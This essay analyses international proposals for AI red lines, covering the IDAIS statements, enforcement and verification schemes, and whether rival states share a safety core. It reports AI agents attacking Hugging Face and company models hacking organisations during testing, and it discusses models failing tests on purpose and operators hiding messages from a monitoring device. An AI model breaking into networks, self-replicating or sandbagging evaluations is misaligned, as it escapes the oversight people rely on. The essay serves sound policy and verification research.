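Neither IDAIS statement that followed the Fudan claim repeated the Oxford call to shut down any system that crosses a red line. Shutting down the eleven models would have been impossible, since anyone may have downloaded them, and no authority existed to rule that they had crossed a line.

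The next meeting after the Fudan claim was held seven months later in Shanghai, where Fudan is based. The signers there responded by asking for verifiable red lines on behaviour. The London text on misuse was not a response to the Hugging Face attack, which came three months after the text.

Individual signers did more than the group. In July 2025 Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Hinton endorsed. It urged developers to preserve their ability to read models' reasoning and warned that changes in training could destroy it. A year later the agents' reasoning was the main evidence of why they had attacked Hugging Face. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

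## What would make the red lines enforceable?

The Beijing signers included an enforcement plan alongside their red lines, and the Venice meeting six months later focused on how to carry it out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to police AI chips, divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of checking compliance. The scientists at Beijing and Venice described rules and institutions in some detail, but the technical means are still mostly at the research stage and work better for checking computing hardware than the behaviour of AI systems.

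### The Beijing roadmap

Enforcement would start with each country requiring developers to register any model or training run above a set level of capability or computing power. Training the largest models occupies thousands of chips for months, so a government looking for such a run would have a good chance of finding it.

National regulators would then adopt the same requirements for keeping systems from crossing the red lines. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets. Because the audit would examine national rules, a careful company in a lax country would lose its foreign customers too, which would give it a reason to lobby for stricter rules at home.

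Developers would have to show that a system could not cross a red line before releasing it, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. IDAIS also asked governments and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The threat of losing markets would work best against countries that depend on foreign customers. The United States and China both have large home markets, and the leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so neither country could hurt the other much this way. The threat also wouldn't cover systems that a company uses only internally, including agents that do AI research.

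### What Venice added

The scientists at Venice proposed that national safety authorities meet through an international body and commit to emergency preparations. These include registering models, reporting incidents, writing contingency plans and agreeing on tripwires, which are events that oblige everyone to respond. A duty to report incidents might have revealed that OpenAI's agents had internet access, which a team there noticed in late May 2026, six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

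The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, sets out how developers would meet the burden of proof. Developers would need only limited testing for a model below an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability that suggests a red line may be near. Above it, they would have to submit a safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve the case before training or release continued. Auditors would need access to the developer's staff, systems and records. After release, automatic checks would shut a model down if someone ran it under conditions that its safety case did not cover.

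The signers also wanted international funds for research on verification, so that states could check developers' claims and eventually one another's. Two published versions of the text differ on the amount. Noema printed a target equal to a third of AI research and development, while IDAIS asked for "a significant fraction". In Noema's version, a developer's safety case must show a low probability of harm, while the IDAIS version requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The IDAIS standard is harder to meet while scientists disagree about how to estimate the risk of losing control.

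### From a red line to a test

Before anyone can test for self-replication, someone must decide what result would count as crossing the line and what must happen before a system gets there. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and no government or developer has adopted them.

1. **Define the line as a measurable result.** Suppose a system crosses it if, with the best tools available, it completes the whole task in at least 50 per cent of attempts. The task is to obtain its own weights, rent a server, install itself there and keep running for a week.
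2. **Set a threshold below the line.** Testers rarely get the best possible performance out of a model, so assume that a more skilled team could double the measured rate. A measured 25 per cent could then mean 50. Subtract five points for improvement before the next test, and the threshold is 20 per cent.
3. **Choose the evaluation.** The model makes 100 attempts in a sealed imitation of the internet.
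4. **Allow for chance.** A model whose true rate in the test is 20 per cent would succeed 13 times or fewer in about one test in twenty. The developer must therefore act at 14 successes.
5. **Fix the response in advance.** At 14 successes or more, the developer locks away the weights, stops training and release, and submits a safety case to independent experts. If they find that the model has reached the line itself, the developer abandons it.

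A cautious rule like this also stops some models that are well below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would reach 14 successes in about one test in eight. Running 400 attempts and raising the trigger to 67 successes would almost eliminate these false alarms, at four times the cost.

The other choices are harder to defend with statistics. The doubling in step 2 is a guess. At the pace of improvement the UK AI Security Institute recorded on its self-replication tests between 2023 and 2025, the five-point allowance would last about two months. A 50 per cent line may also be too lenient, because a system can try again. A system with a 5 per cent success rate would have a 64 per cent chance of making at least one working copy in twenty independent attempts.

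Giving a model more attempts doesn't help if it fails on purpose. Testers can reduce the risk of deliberate failure by training a copy of the model to do the task as well as it can before measuring its ability. A test for power-seeking could count how often an agent takes access it was not given, once regulators agree on what "unduly" means.

### What rivals could check

A state may be unwilling to hold back its own AI developers unless it can see that its rivals are doing the same. Companies have a similar problem. According to Fortune (2026), experts say no single developer can credibly slow down alone, and the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying that everyone else has slowed too.

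Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews, divide the task in two. An inspector has to confirm that the computing a country declares is what the country says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing elsewhere. They describe six kinds of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
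- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

States could use whistleblowers and interviews almost immediately, though these methods depend on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers have substantially improved them.

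An inspector also has to check a rival's data centre without learning its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically work out the data from it. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator has to keep the original data.

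Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there test the data against the agreed rules without showing it to the inspector. If an operator misreports a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, however much traffic the data centre handles.

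Cankaya and colleagues also assume that each side will try to cheat the other through the device. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The device also rewrites spare fields in each data packet and changes the packet's timing, because an operator could hide messages in either. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

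The device would not stop a secret computation, but it would make it hard to send the results out through the cables. Someone would still have to watch the building for other connections. The device also cannot reveal an undeclared data centre, and its designers leave it to others to judge whether the recorded work broke a rule.

### Why behaviour is harder to check than hardware

Inspectors can count hardware. In the late 1980s, under a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. AI chips can be counted too. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and large numbers of them are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity.

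A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and what happens during a task. The same weights might be harmless in a chatbot but able to copy themselves when a programmer connects them to a command line. An inspector would have to make sure that the model under test was the one the developer used, that nobody had retrained it since, and that the test gave it realistic tools.

Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit without knowing whether that limit makes anyone safer. The main hardware checks apply to thousands of chips running for months. The smallest model that replicated in the Fudan experiments could run on a good personal computer, so inspectors watching large data centres probably wouldn't notice an escaped copy.

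For this reason, a much stricter agreement could be easier to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. Inspectors would look for large training runs rather than having to test each new model for each forbidden behaviour. But the countries with the strongest AI industries would give up far more than under the Beijing list.

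Even a halt would need more than hardware controls, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by one of the draft's co-authors, lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready to use and that others may turn out to be undesirable. Searching laboratories for banned research would intrude on science much more than counting chips.

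### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, one of the Cold War precedents that red-line campaigners cite, opened for signature in 1972. It prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for more than a decade about whether to believe it. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected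 to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed.

The ban on biological weapons still had some value, because governments no longer openly defend possessing them. The United States gave up little by accepting it, since Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Talks on adding inspections broke down in 2001, and the convention still has none.

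An unverified ban on AI self-replication would be at least as easy to break as the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, needed a civilian cover story, but an AI laboratory would not, because the skills that let a model copy itself are useful in ordinary programming. An accident might expose a violation, as the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak nearly did. But if an AI agent broke into another country's network, that country could not easily tell whether the agent had acted on its own or on orders, unless it had the right to inspect the agent's records. Defectors did more than the treaty to expose the Soviet programme, which supports the case for protecting whistleblowers in AI companies.

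### The October 2026 letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body on containment. Containment means restricting what a system can reach and do from where it runs. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set containment standards and keep a register of serious failures, which would eventually become public.

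By then, several companies besides OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by their models. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during testing, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in a cybersecurity test, and one of Meta's models hacked another company. The scientists predicted that without immediate changes, future incidents would be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure".

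In the short term, they wanted developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet. They also wanted better research on making models behave as their makers intend, but did not think developers should rely on models always doing so. Their proposal is easier to enforce than the Beijing clauses because an inspector can check whether a test machine has a network connection without predicting what the model would do with one.

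Disconnecting AI systems from the internet is more practical in testing than in everyday use, because many useful agents need internet access. The signatories accepted this and proposed common standards for when to allow a connection, according to Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, said basic steps such as isolating the test environment could have prevented some of the year's break-ins. He compared the proposed register to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns, and said countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations.

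LeCun did not sign, although his own account of the incidents suggests engineering remedies such as better containment. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that its AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked with other G7 governments about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models. The letter itself does not create a body or give anyone legal authority over developers.

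### Which proposals anyone has accepted at a cost

No state has made access to its market depend on an international audit, and none has agreed to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. The European Union has come closest to the first step of the Beijing roadmap. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can fine them or order a model off the European market. Apart from Mistral in France, Europe has few frontier developers, so most of the burden falls on foreign companies.

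The Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which could slow both armies, did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two countries' incident channel and the Call for Control involve even less sacrifice, because neither obliges anyone to stop building a system. Even cooperation among allies has depended on Washington's consent. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to their models for safety testing.

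Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports that companies promised at Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Keeping that promise could become expensive, but each company decides for itself whether it has reduced the risks enough. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement.

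Anthropic has accepted two smaller constraints, a waiting period for new models and an investigation by METR, but it chose the length of the wait and decided which evidence to redact. If independent experts could reject a company's safety case, as the Venice signers proposed, Anthropic would no longer make such decisions itself.

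## Does agreement on prohibitions prove that a shared safety core exists?

Agreement on a list of prohibitions does not prove that a shared safety core exists, because rivals can accept the same rule for different reasons. Each side may think the forbidden act is wrong by its own moral standards, both may accept the rule without settling the reasons for it, or the rule may simply suit both for the moment. The signed text looks the same in each case, but the reasons affect how long the agreement lasts and what happens in doubtful cases.

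### Three ways for rivals to agree

John Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how a constitutional democracy can stay stable when its citizens hold conflicting religious and moral beliefs. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for moral reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Catholic and an atheist might both support freedom of conscience, the Catholic because he thinks forced faith is worthless and the atheist because he thinks the state should not judge beliefs.

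Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it serves its interests. Its stability is "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". His examples include a treaty between two rival states and religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe, when Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should enforce the true faith, and either side would have ended toleration once it was strong enough. The 1972 treaty on missile defences ended in much this way. The United States withdrew in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States wanted protection against smaller missile powers.

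Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could become an overlapping consensus if people came to value an arrangement they had first accepted reluctantly. So a self-interested bargain might develop into a shared core. But he was writing about citizens under one constitution, and rival states have no common courts or elections to encourage that change.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, described a third possibility, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a rule or a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. People can vote for the same law protecting endangered species out of duty to nature, to keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein was most interested in agreement on particular cases. For example, judges with opposed theories of punishment can agree that a driver broke a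 60-mile-per-hour speed limit.

He also described a looser form, in which people agree on a general principle but not on what it requires. Legislators do this when they require an agency's rules to be "reasonable" or "feasible", and people who had no part in the agreement later decide what those words mean. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that agreements on abstractions such as free speech make it possible to write a constitution, but that living under one depends on agreement about particular practices.

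Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about much more advanced AI. They considered such an agreement suitable when a dispute won't end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They also gave three warnings. The agreement may break down suddenly because nobody has worked out its limits. It may prevent a debate that would have led to a better policy. And if it settles on a vague principle, such as a duty to develop AI responsibly, the parties get neither an honest debate nor a usable rule.

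### What the statements' texts support

The only reason the Beijing signers gave for their red lines was that AI could bring catastrophe on humanity. They did not appeal to human rights, religion or any theory of government, so their text cannot show whether the Chinese and Western signers each had moral reasons of their own. Separate writings would be better evidence. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, who work in Beijing, have made their own case for red lines against existential risk, but they give the same reason as the joint statement. This shows a common fear for human survival, but not that two moral traditions arrived at the same rule.

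The texts best fit Sunstein's looser form of agreement. The Beijing signers wrote "unduly" into the power clause, accepting a principle but leaving its meaning to whoever applies it. The clause on weapons of mass destruction is more precise because it refers to treaties that already define biological and chemical weapons.

The Global Call is looser still, and Segerie describes it as "intentionally broad" about where the lines lie. A critic on the forum where he announced it predicted conflict later on, because people might have thought they were signing very different things. Segerie conceded that negotiating the lines could be painful, but argued that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants enforce a numerical limit on the risk of disaster even though the exact number is arbitrary. An arbitrary threshold can therefore work once set, but it doesn't follow that the signers would accept the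 same one.

The enforcement plans rely on self-interest. The Beijing signers wanted to close markets to countries with weak rules, and IDAIS proposed "incentives and penalty mechanisms" at Venice. Planning for penalties shows that the scientists did not expect moral conviction to be enough, though it doesn't prove that conviction is lacking, since every legal system punishes murder. The Venice signers also called AI safety a global public good. A public good benefits even those who don't contribute to it, so each state is tempted to let others provide it.

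Most likely, the scientists agreed on the prohibitions without needing to agree on the reasons for them (an "incompletely theorised agreement"), then offered governments a bargain based on self-interest. Neither text gives much evidence of an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense.

### Cooperation without shared principles

Cooperation on AI may not require shared principles. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues reached this view in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), after a 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese universities. They think misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East and West than people suppose. For example, Western writers often describe China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it is several separate schemes.

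ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors also argue that countries need common rules in only some areas. They say each region can set its own standards for AI in healthcare, where cultures weigh the trade-offs differently, but military AI that could escalate a crisis faster than people can react needs an international agreement. They add that people who disagree about abstract values can still agree on practice, and give as examples human rights, which Western and Buddhist thinkers have justified in different ways, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

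The nuclear example is poor because no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. Human rights are a better example, although governments that endorse the same rights apply them very differently.

The paper attributes to Wong the objection that norms acceptable to every culture may be too "thin" to have any moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm with several independent justifications is sturdier than a norm with one. They limit this reply to cases where each side has substantial reasons, and agree with Wong that a pact without them would be a concern. Their defence therefore would not cover a truce based only on interests. The objection also applies to some AI norms more than others. "Human control" is thin because nearly any government can claim to exercise it, while a ban on a system copying its files to another machine rules out particular acts.

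The paper suggests that agreements to avoid threats to safety and security may be an easier place to start, because every culture values both. This is close to claiming a shared safety core, but it only predicts where talks would be easiest. The Beijing statement, four years later, partly confirmed this prediction. Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* attributes a stronger claim to the group, that a settlement on international AI law is achievable in the near term. The group's published argument is more cautious and recognises that deep disagreements will remain about the relationship between the individual, society and the state.

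### The signers already worried about extreme risk

The organisers of the International Dialogues invited people who took catastrophic AI risk seriously, so their agreement is little evidence of what anyone else thinks. If only a fifth of AI scientists in each country would accept the Beijing list, an organiser who invited only people from that fifth would still get a unanimous text, just as she would if nine-tenths accepted it. Later statements add less evidence because the same people keep signing. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' list, names Yao as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice texts.

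Surveys of the wider field give mixed results. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a study of thousands of written answers from AI researchers. Only 3 per cent were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and this concern was not among the top ten. In another survey, half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 5 per cent or more.

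Selection may have affected that second survey too. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the survey's organisers approached about 20,000 researchers, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought the questions assumed an existential threat. About one in seven answered, and researchers who found the subject worthwhile were probably more likely to respond.

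The two findings are compatible, since a researcher can think disinformation is the most pressing problem and still see a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Neither bears directly on the red lines, because someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely may still want to ban self-replicating systems.

The best reply to the selection objection is that the shared-core hypothesis is about political differences, and the organisers selected participants for their worry about AI, not for their politics. At the Beijing meeting, worried scientists from rival countries drafted prohibitions without splitting along national lines. This reply is good, but it covers only people who are already worried. The meeting was also a weak test of political differences, because a Chinese scientist cannot easily criticise the government's politics when officials are present.

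Limits on public debate in China make selection harder to assess. Few people there speak publicly as AI pessimists, and The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026) suggests that officials who promote AI as a source of economic growth may be silencing some of them. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines. So the lack of public alarm does not show that Chinese people are unconcerned, and the few who can speak freely about catastrophe may not be typical.

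Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, offer some independent evidence from an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. The students ranked AI last among possible threats to human existence. Yet 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61 per cent thought that cooperation between the United States and China was necessary to develop it safely. So people can be optimistic about AI and still support limits on it. But the students all came from China's two leading universities, and a general wish for regulation is much less specific than a red line.

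Concern about these risks also appears in official Chinese documents, outside the scientists' meetings. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects examples, including the standards committee's warnings about recursive self-improvement and deceptive models. The collection is selective because MIRI campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development and was looking for encouraging statements. The passages are genuine, but most describe a danger without prohibiting anything.

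A survey could settle much of this. It would ask random samples of AI researchers, officials and the public in several countries whether they support each prohibition and how likely they think a catastrophe is. If most people who thought a catastrophe unlikely still supported the ban on self-replication, the selection objection would fail for that red line.

### Signing cost them nothing

Signing the Beijing statement did not oblige anyone to give up a product, a contract or a budget. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and listeners have reason to discount them, because someone who doesn't intend to keep a promise can make it as easily as someone who does.

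Some signers took a risk, though. Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophe contradict the optimism that officials promote, although the risk to those who signed in Beijing was smaller than this suggests, since senior officials came to hear them. Employees of AI companies signed the Global Call when their employers had not. Some of China's leading AI thinkers have also built a safety institute (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which takes far more work than signing a statement. The institute is evidence that they take the problem seriously, but it doesn't commit any Chinese developer to a limit.

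Non-binding statements can still work when the speakers want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road gain nothing by lying about which side they will take, so a hand signal is enough. Such statements work badly when each party would gain by breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

Rivals mostly share an interest in preventing self-replication. A developer gains nothing from a copy of its model that it can't control, and neither does a rival, so a statement that both want to avoid this is believable even though making it required no sacrifice. Recursive self-improvement is different, because a developer that continues while others stop could gain a large lead. The Beijing statement puts both in one clause, but the objection that signing required no sacrifice is much stronger against self-improvement. It is also fairly strong against the power clause, since a company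 or an army might profit from an agent that acquires more access than its rules allow.

How signers act when a red line conflicts with their own interests would decide whether they share a safety core. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Global Call, publishes the weights of its models. If it held back a strong model because tests showed that the model could copy itself unaided, that would show that its signature was a real commitment. Publishing the model anyway would suggest that the company had endorsed the principle without expecting to apply it.

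### Who may command an AI

The replication clause does not specify whose "human approval" counts. A critic can argue that this hides the main political question of who may rightly give an AI system orders. The Chinese government might have the ruling party in mind, while the US government might mean a private company answerable to courts. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues list the integration of civil, private and military sectors as a lasting disagreement between regions. Where an army and a company work closely together, it may be unclear which of them operates a system.

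Sunstein's account explains why the gaps in the Beijing clauses matter. National regulators would fill them, and their governments disagree about authority far more than the scientists did. The word "unduly" leaves a similar gap in the power clause.

Defenders of the clauses can reply that many sound prohibitions depend on a disputed idea of authority. The Soviet Union and the United States both forbade theft, which means taking something without the owner's consent, though they disagreed over whether a private person could own a factory. Similarly, two governments could agree that an AI system must not copy itself without the consent of whoever is in charge, and let each country decide who that is.

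The comparison with theft holds well inside one country but fails when two authorities claim the same system. Cross-border property disputes usually end up in court, but no court has jurisdiction over a model when a developer in one country forbids it to replicate and a ministry in another orders it to. The comparison also does not help citizens against their own state. If a government told an AI agent to keep running after a court had ordered its shutdown, the agent would still have a human's approval.

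Experts in the private talks between the two countries seem to recognise the problem. According to Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, their discussions include the clarification of terms as well as the risks themselves. The next step would be to put hard cases to American and Chinese officials separately:

- A security ministry orders a company to let its model copy itself onto servers abroad, and the company's engineers refuse.
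- A court orders an agent to shut down, and the executive tells it to continue.
- A developer withdraws permission for a copy that a foreign customer has paid for and wants to keep.

The two sides might disagree about who has authority in each case but agree that the system must stop while authority is in dispute. That would be a useful shared rule. If either side held that its own government's approval settles every case, they would share only the rule that AI systems must obey some authority.

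### Who chose the subjects

Critics in AI ethics argue that the scientists made a political choice about which harms count as universal when they chose catastrophe and left out surveillance, labour and inequality, even though their list contains no political demands. Responsible AI UK found that researchers' worries were more immediate and more social than extinction. The Tsinghua and Peking students rated surveillance, which the Beijing statement omits, as their top concern about AI, ahead of disinformation and existential risk.

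The objection is also about who takes part in making the rules. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which draws on interviews, reports that widely used AI ethics frameworks fail to translate across contexts because they build in particular cultural assumptions about harm and fairness. Interviewees also blamed rigid institutions and unequal participation. They wanted to change how countries make the rules, not just adapt existing rules to local conditions.

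*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) criticises the habit of treating cultural difference as a burden to manage on the way to uniform rules. It also rejects the opposite view, that cultures can't understand one another's ethics, because that view makes collaboration impossible. It proposes instead that shared values should come out of open disagreement. The Venice signers did nearly the reverse when they asked states to separate safety from geopolitical competition.

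The obvious defence of the agenda is that some harms cross borders regardless of national law. A parliament can ban face recognition on its own streets, but it can't keep out a self-replicating system that escaped from a laboratory elsewhere. Countries without frontier developers would suffer the damage and have no say over the cause, so an international ban might help them most. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of September 2026, but Kenya and South Africa signed it, which suggests that the concern isn't confined to rich countries or those that build frontier AI.

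That defence justifies international rules for catastrophic risks, but it does not justify devoting most of diplomats' and campaigners' limited time to them. Some of the harms the scientists left out also cross borders. Companies sell surveillance systems abroad, and work moves between countries when AI changes its cost.

Stix and Maas think the conflict between addressing present and future harms is often exaggerated, and they name policies that serve both concerns, such as limits on systems that shape what citizens see and believe. People worried about today's surveillance have a reason to support such limits, as do people who fear that a future government could use AI to make its values permanent. But Beijing and Washington would find this kind of policy the hardest to discuss together.

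Testing the agenda would require letting other people write it. Panels in Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, for example, could draft prohibitions without seeing the existing lists. The themes that recurred at the Global Call's workshops are weaker evidence, because participants had accepted an invitation to discuss unacceptable AI risks. If panels with a freer choice of subject also put loss of control near the top, that would be good evidence that the core is shared. If they left it out but readily accepted it when someone raised it, the scientists would have identified a real concern but exaggerated its priority.

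### When uses join the list

Another objection is that the agreement holds only while the list is confined to AI behaviour. After the Athens workshop, its organisers wrote of a growing global consensus that some AI uses and behaviours are incompatible with "human safety and democratic values", as The Future Society put it. A Chinese official could accept "human safety" but would have trouble with "democratic values". Participants thought that the presence of non-democratic states limited how far red lines based on human rights could go.

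However, the clearest line that the United States and China share, human control over nuclear launch decisions, concerns a use of AI. Disputes over use also don't always divide democracies from their rivals. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues count 28 countries that supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed it, while China supported banning the weapons' use on the battlefield but not their development.

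Courts are another area of possible agreement. Athens participants proposed that AI should never decide a criminal sentence, and China's highest court told judges in 2022 that AI may assist them but not decide cases in their place. Agreement is harder on rules that would limit a state's power over its own critics, such as a ban on surveillance based on political belief.

A list of red lines that covers only AI behaviour is not politically neutral. An AI system that never copies itself, seeks power or deceives its overseers is a more obedient tool, which benefits whoever gives the orders. Dissidents, for example, have little reason to welcome a surveillance system that the police control perfectly. This is one argument for covering both uses and behaviours in one set of red lines, as *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* does. The counterargument is that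 a combined list would give every government something to refuse, and that an uncontrolled system would endanger dissidents too.

A later statement on self-improvement from the Global Call's lead organisers was a rough trial, because it left out the political uses. The Chinese bodies behind the Global Call still did not sign the later statement in its first days, so removing those uses was not enough by itself. A proper trial would ask comparable groups of officials and organisations to support either a list of behaviours or the same list with surveillance and social scoring added. If support for the longer list were much lower, mostly in some countries, that would confirm the objection.

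### How much to give up

Two governments can agree that an act is terrible and disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both would give up 1 per cent of a year's national income to lower the chance of an uncontrolled, self-replicating AI by one percentage point. A proposed pause in development would cost each 2 per cent of a year's income and halve the chance if both complied. If only the first government paused, the chance would fall by only a tenth.

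| | First government | Second government | First government, if the second does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its estimate of the risk | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Reduction from the pause | 5 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Most it would pay | 5% of income | 0.5% of income | 1% of income |
| Decision at a cost of 2% | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

Two governments could agree on how bad an AI disaster would be and both sign a statement condemning self-replication, yet neither might pause. One could refuse to pause because it thinks the risk is small, and the other could then refuse because it would be acting alone. Such different risk estimates are plausible, since AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of disaster.

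A government that does this calculation is not treating the prohibition as a red line, because its decision depends on how much it would lose by complying, as it would for any other safety rule. The Beijing signers gave a figure for spending on safety research but none for the growth or military advantage a country should be ready to lose. They may have thought the term "red line" made a figure unnecessary.

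Researchers could measure how much people would give up for a ban by asking officials and members of the public to choose between packages that combine one with slower growth, a later cure for some disease or a rival's temporary lead. The results would show at what point support collapses in each country. People make themselves look good when they answer hypothetical questions, so real decisions would be better evidence, and current decisions suggest that both sides would have to give up a lot. The Star reports that China's AI+ plan aims to spread AI through more than 70 per cent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, while Trump has set his own limit on what AI rules may cost.
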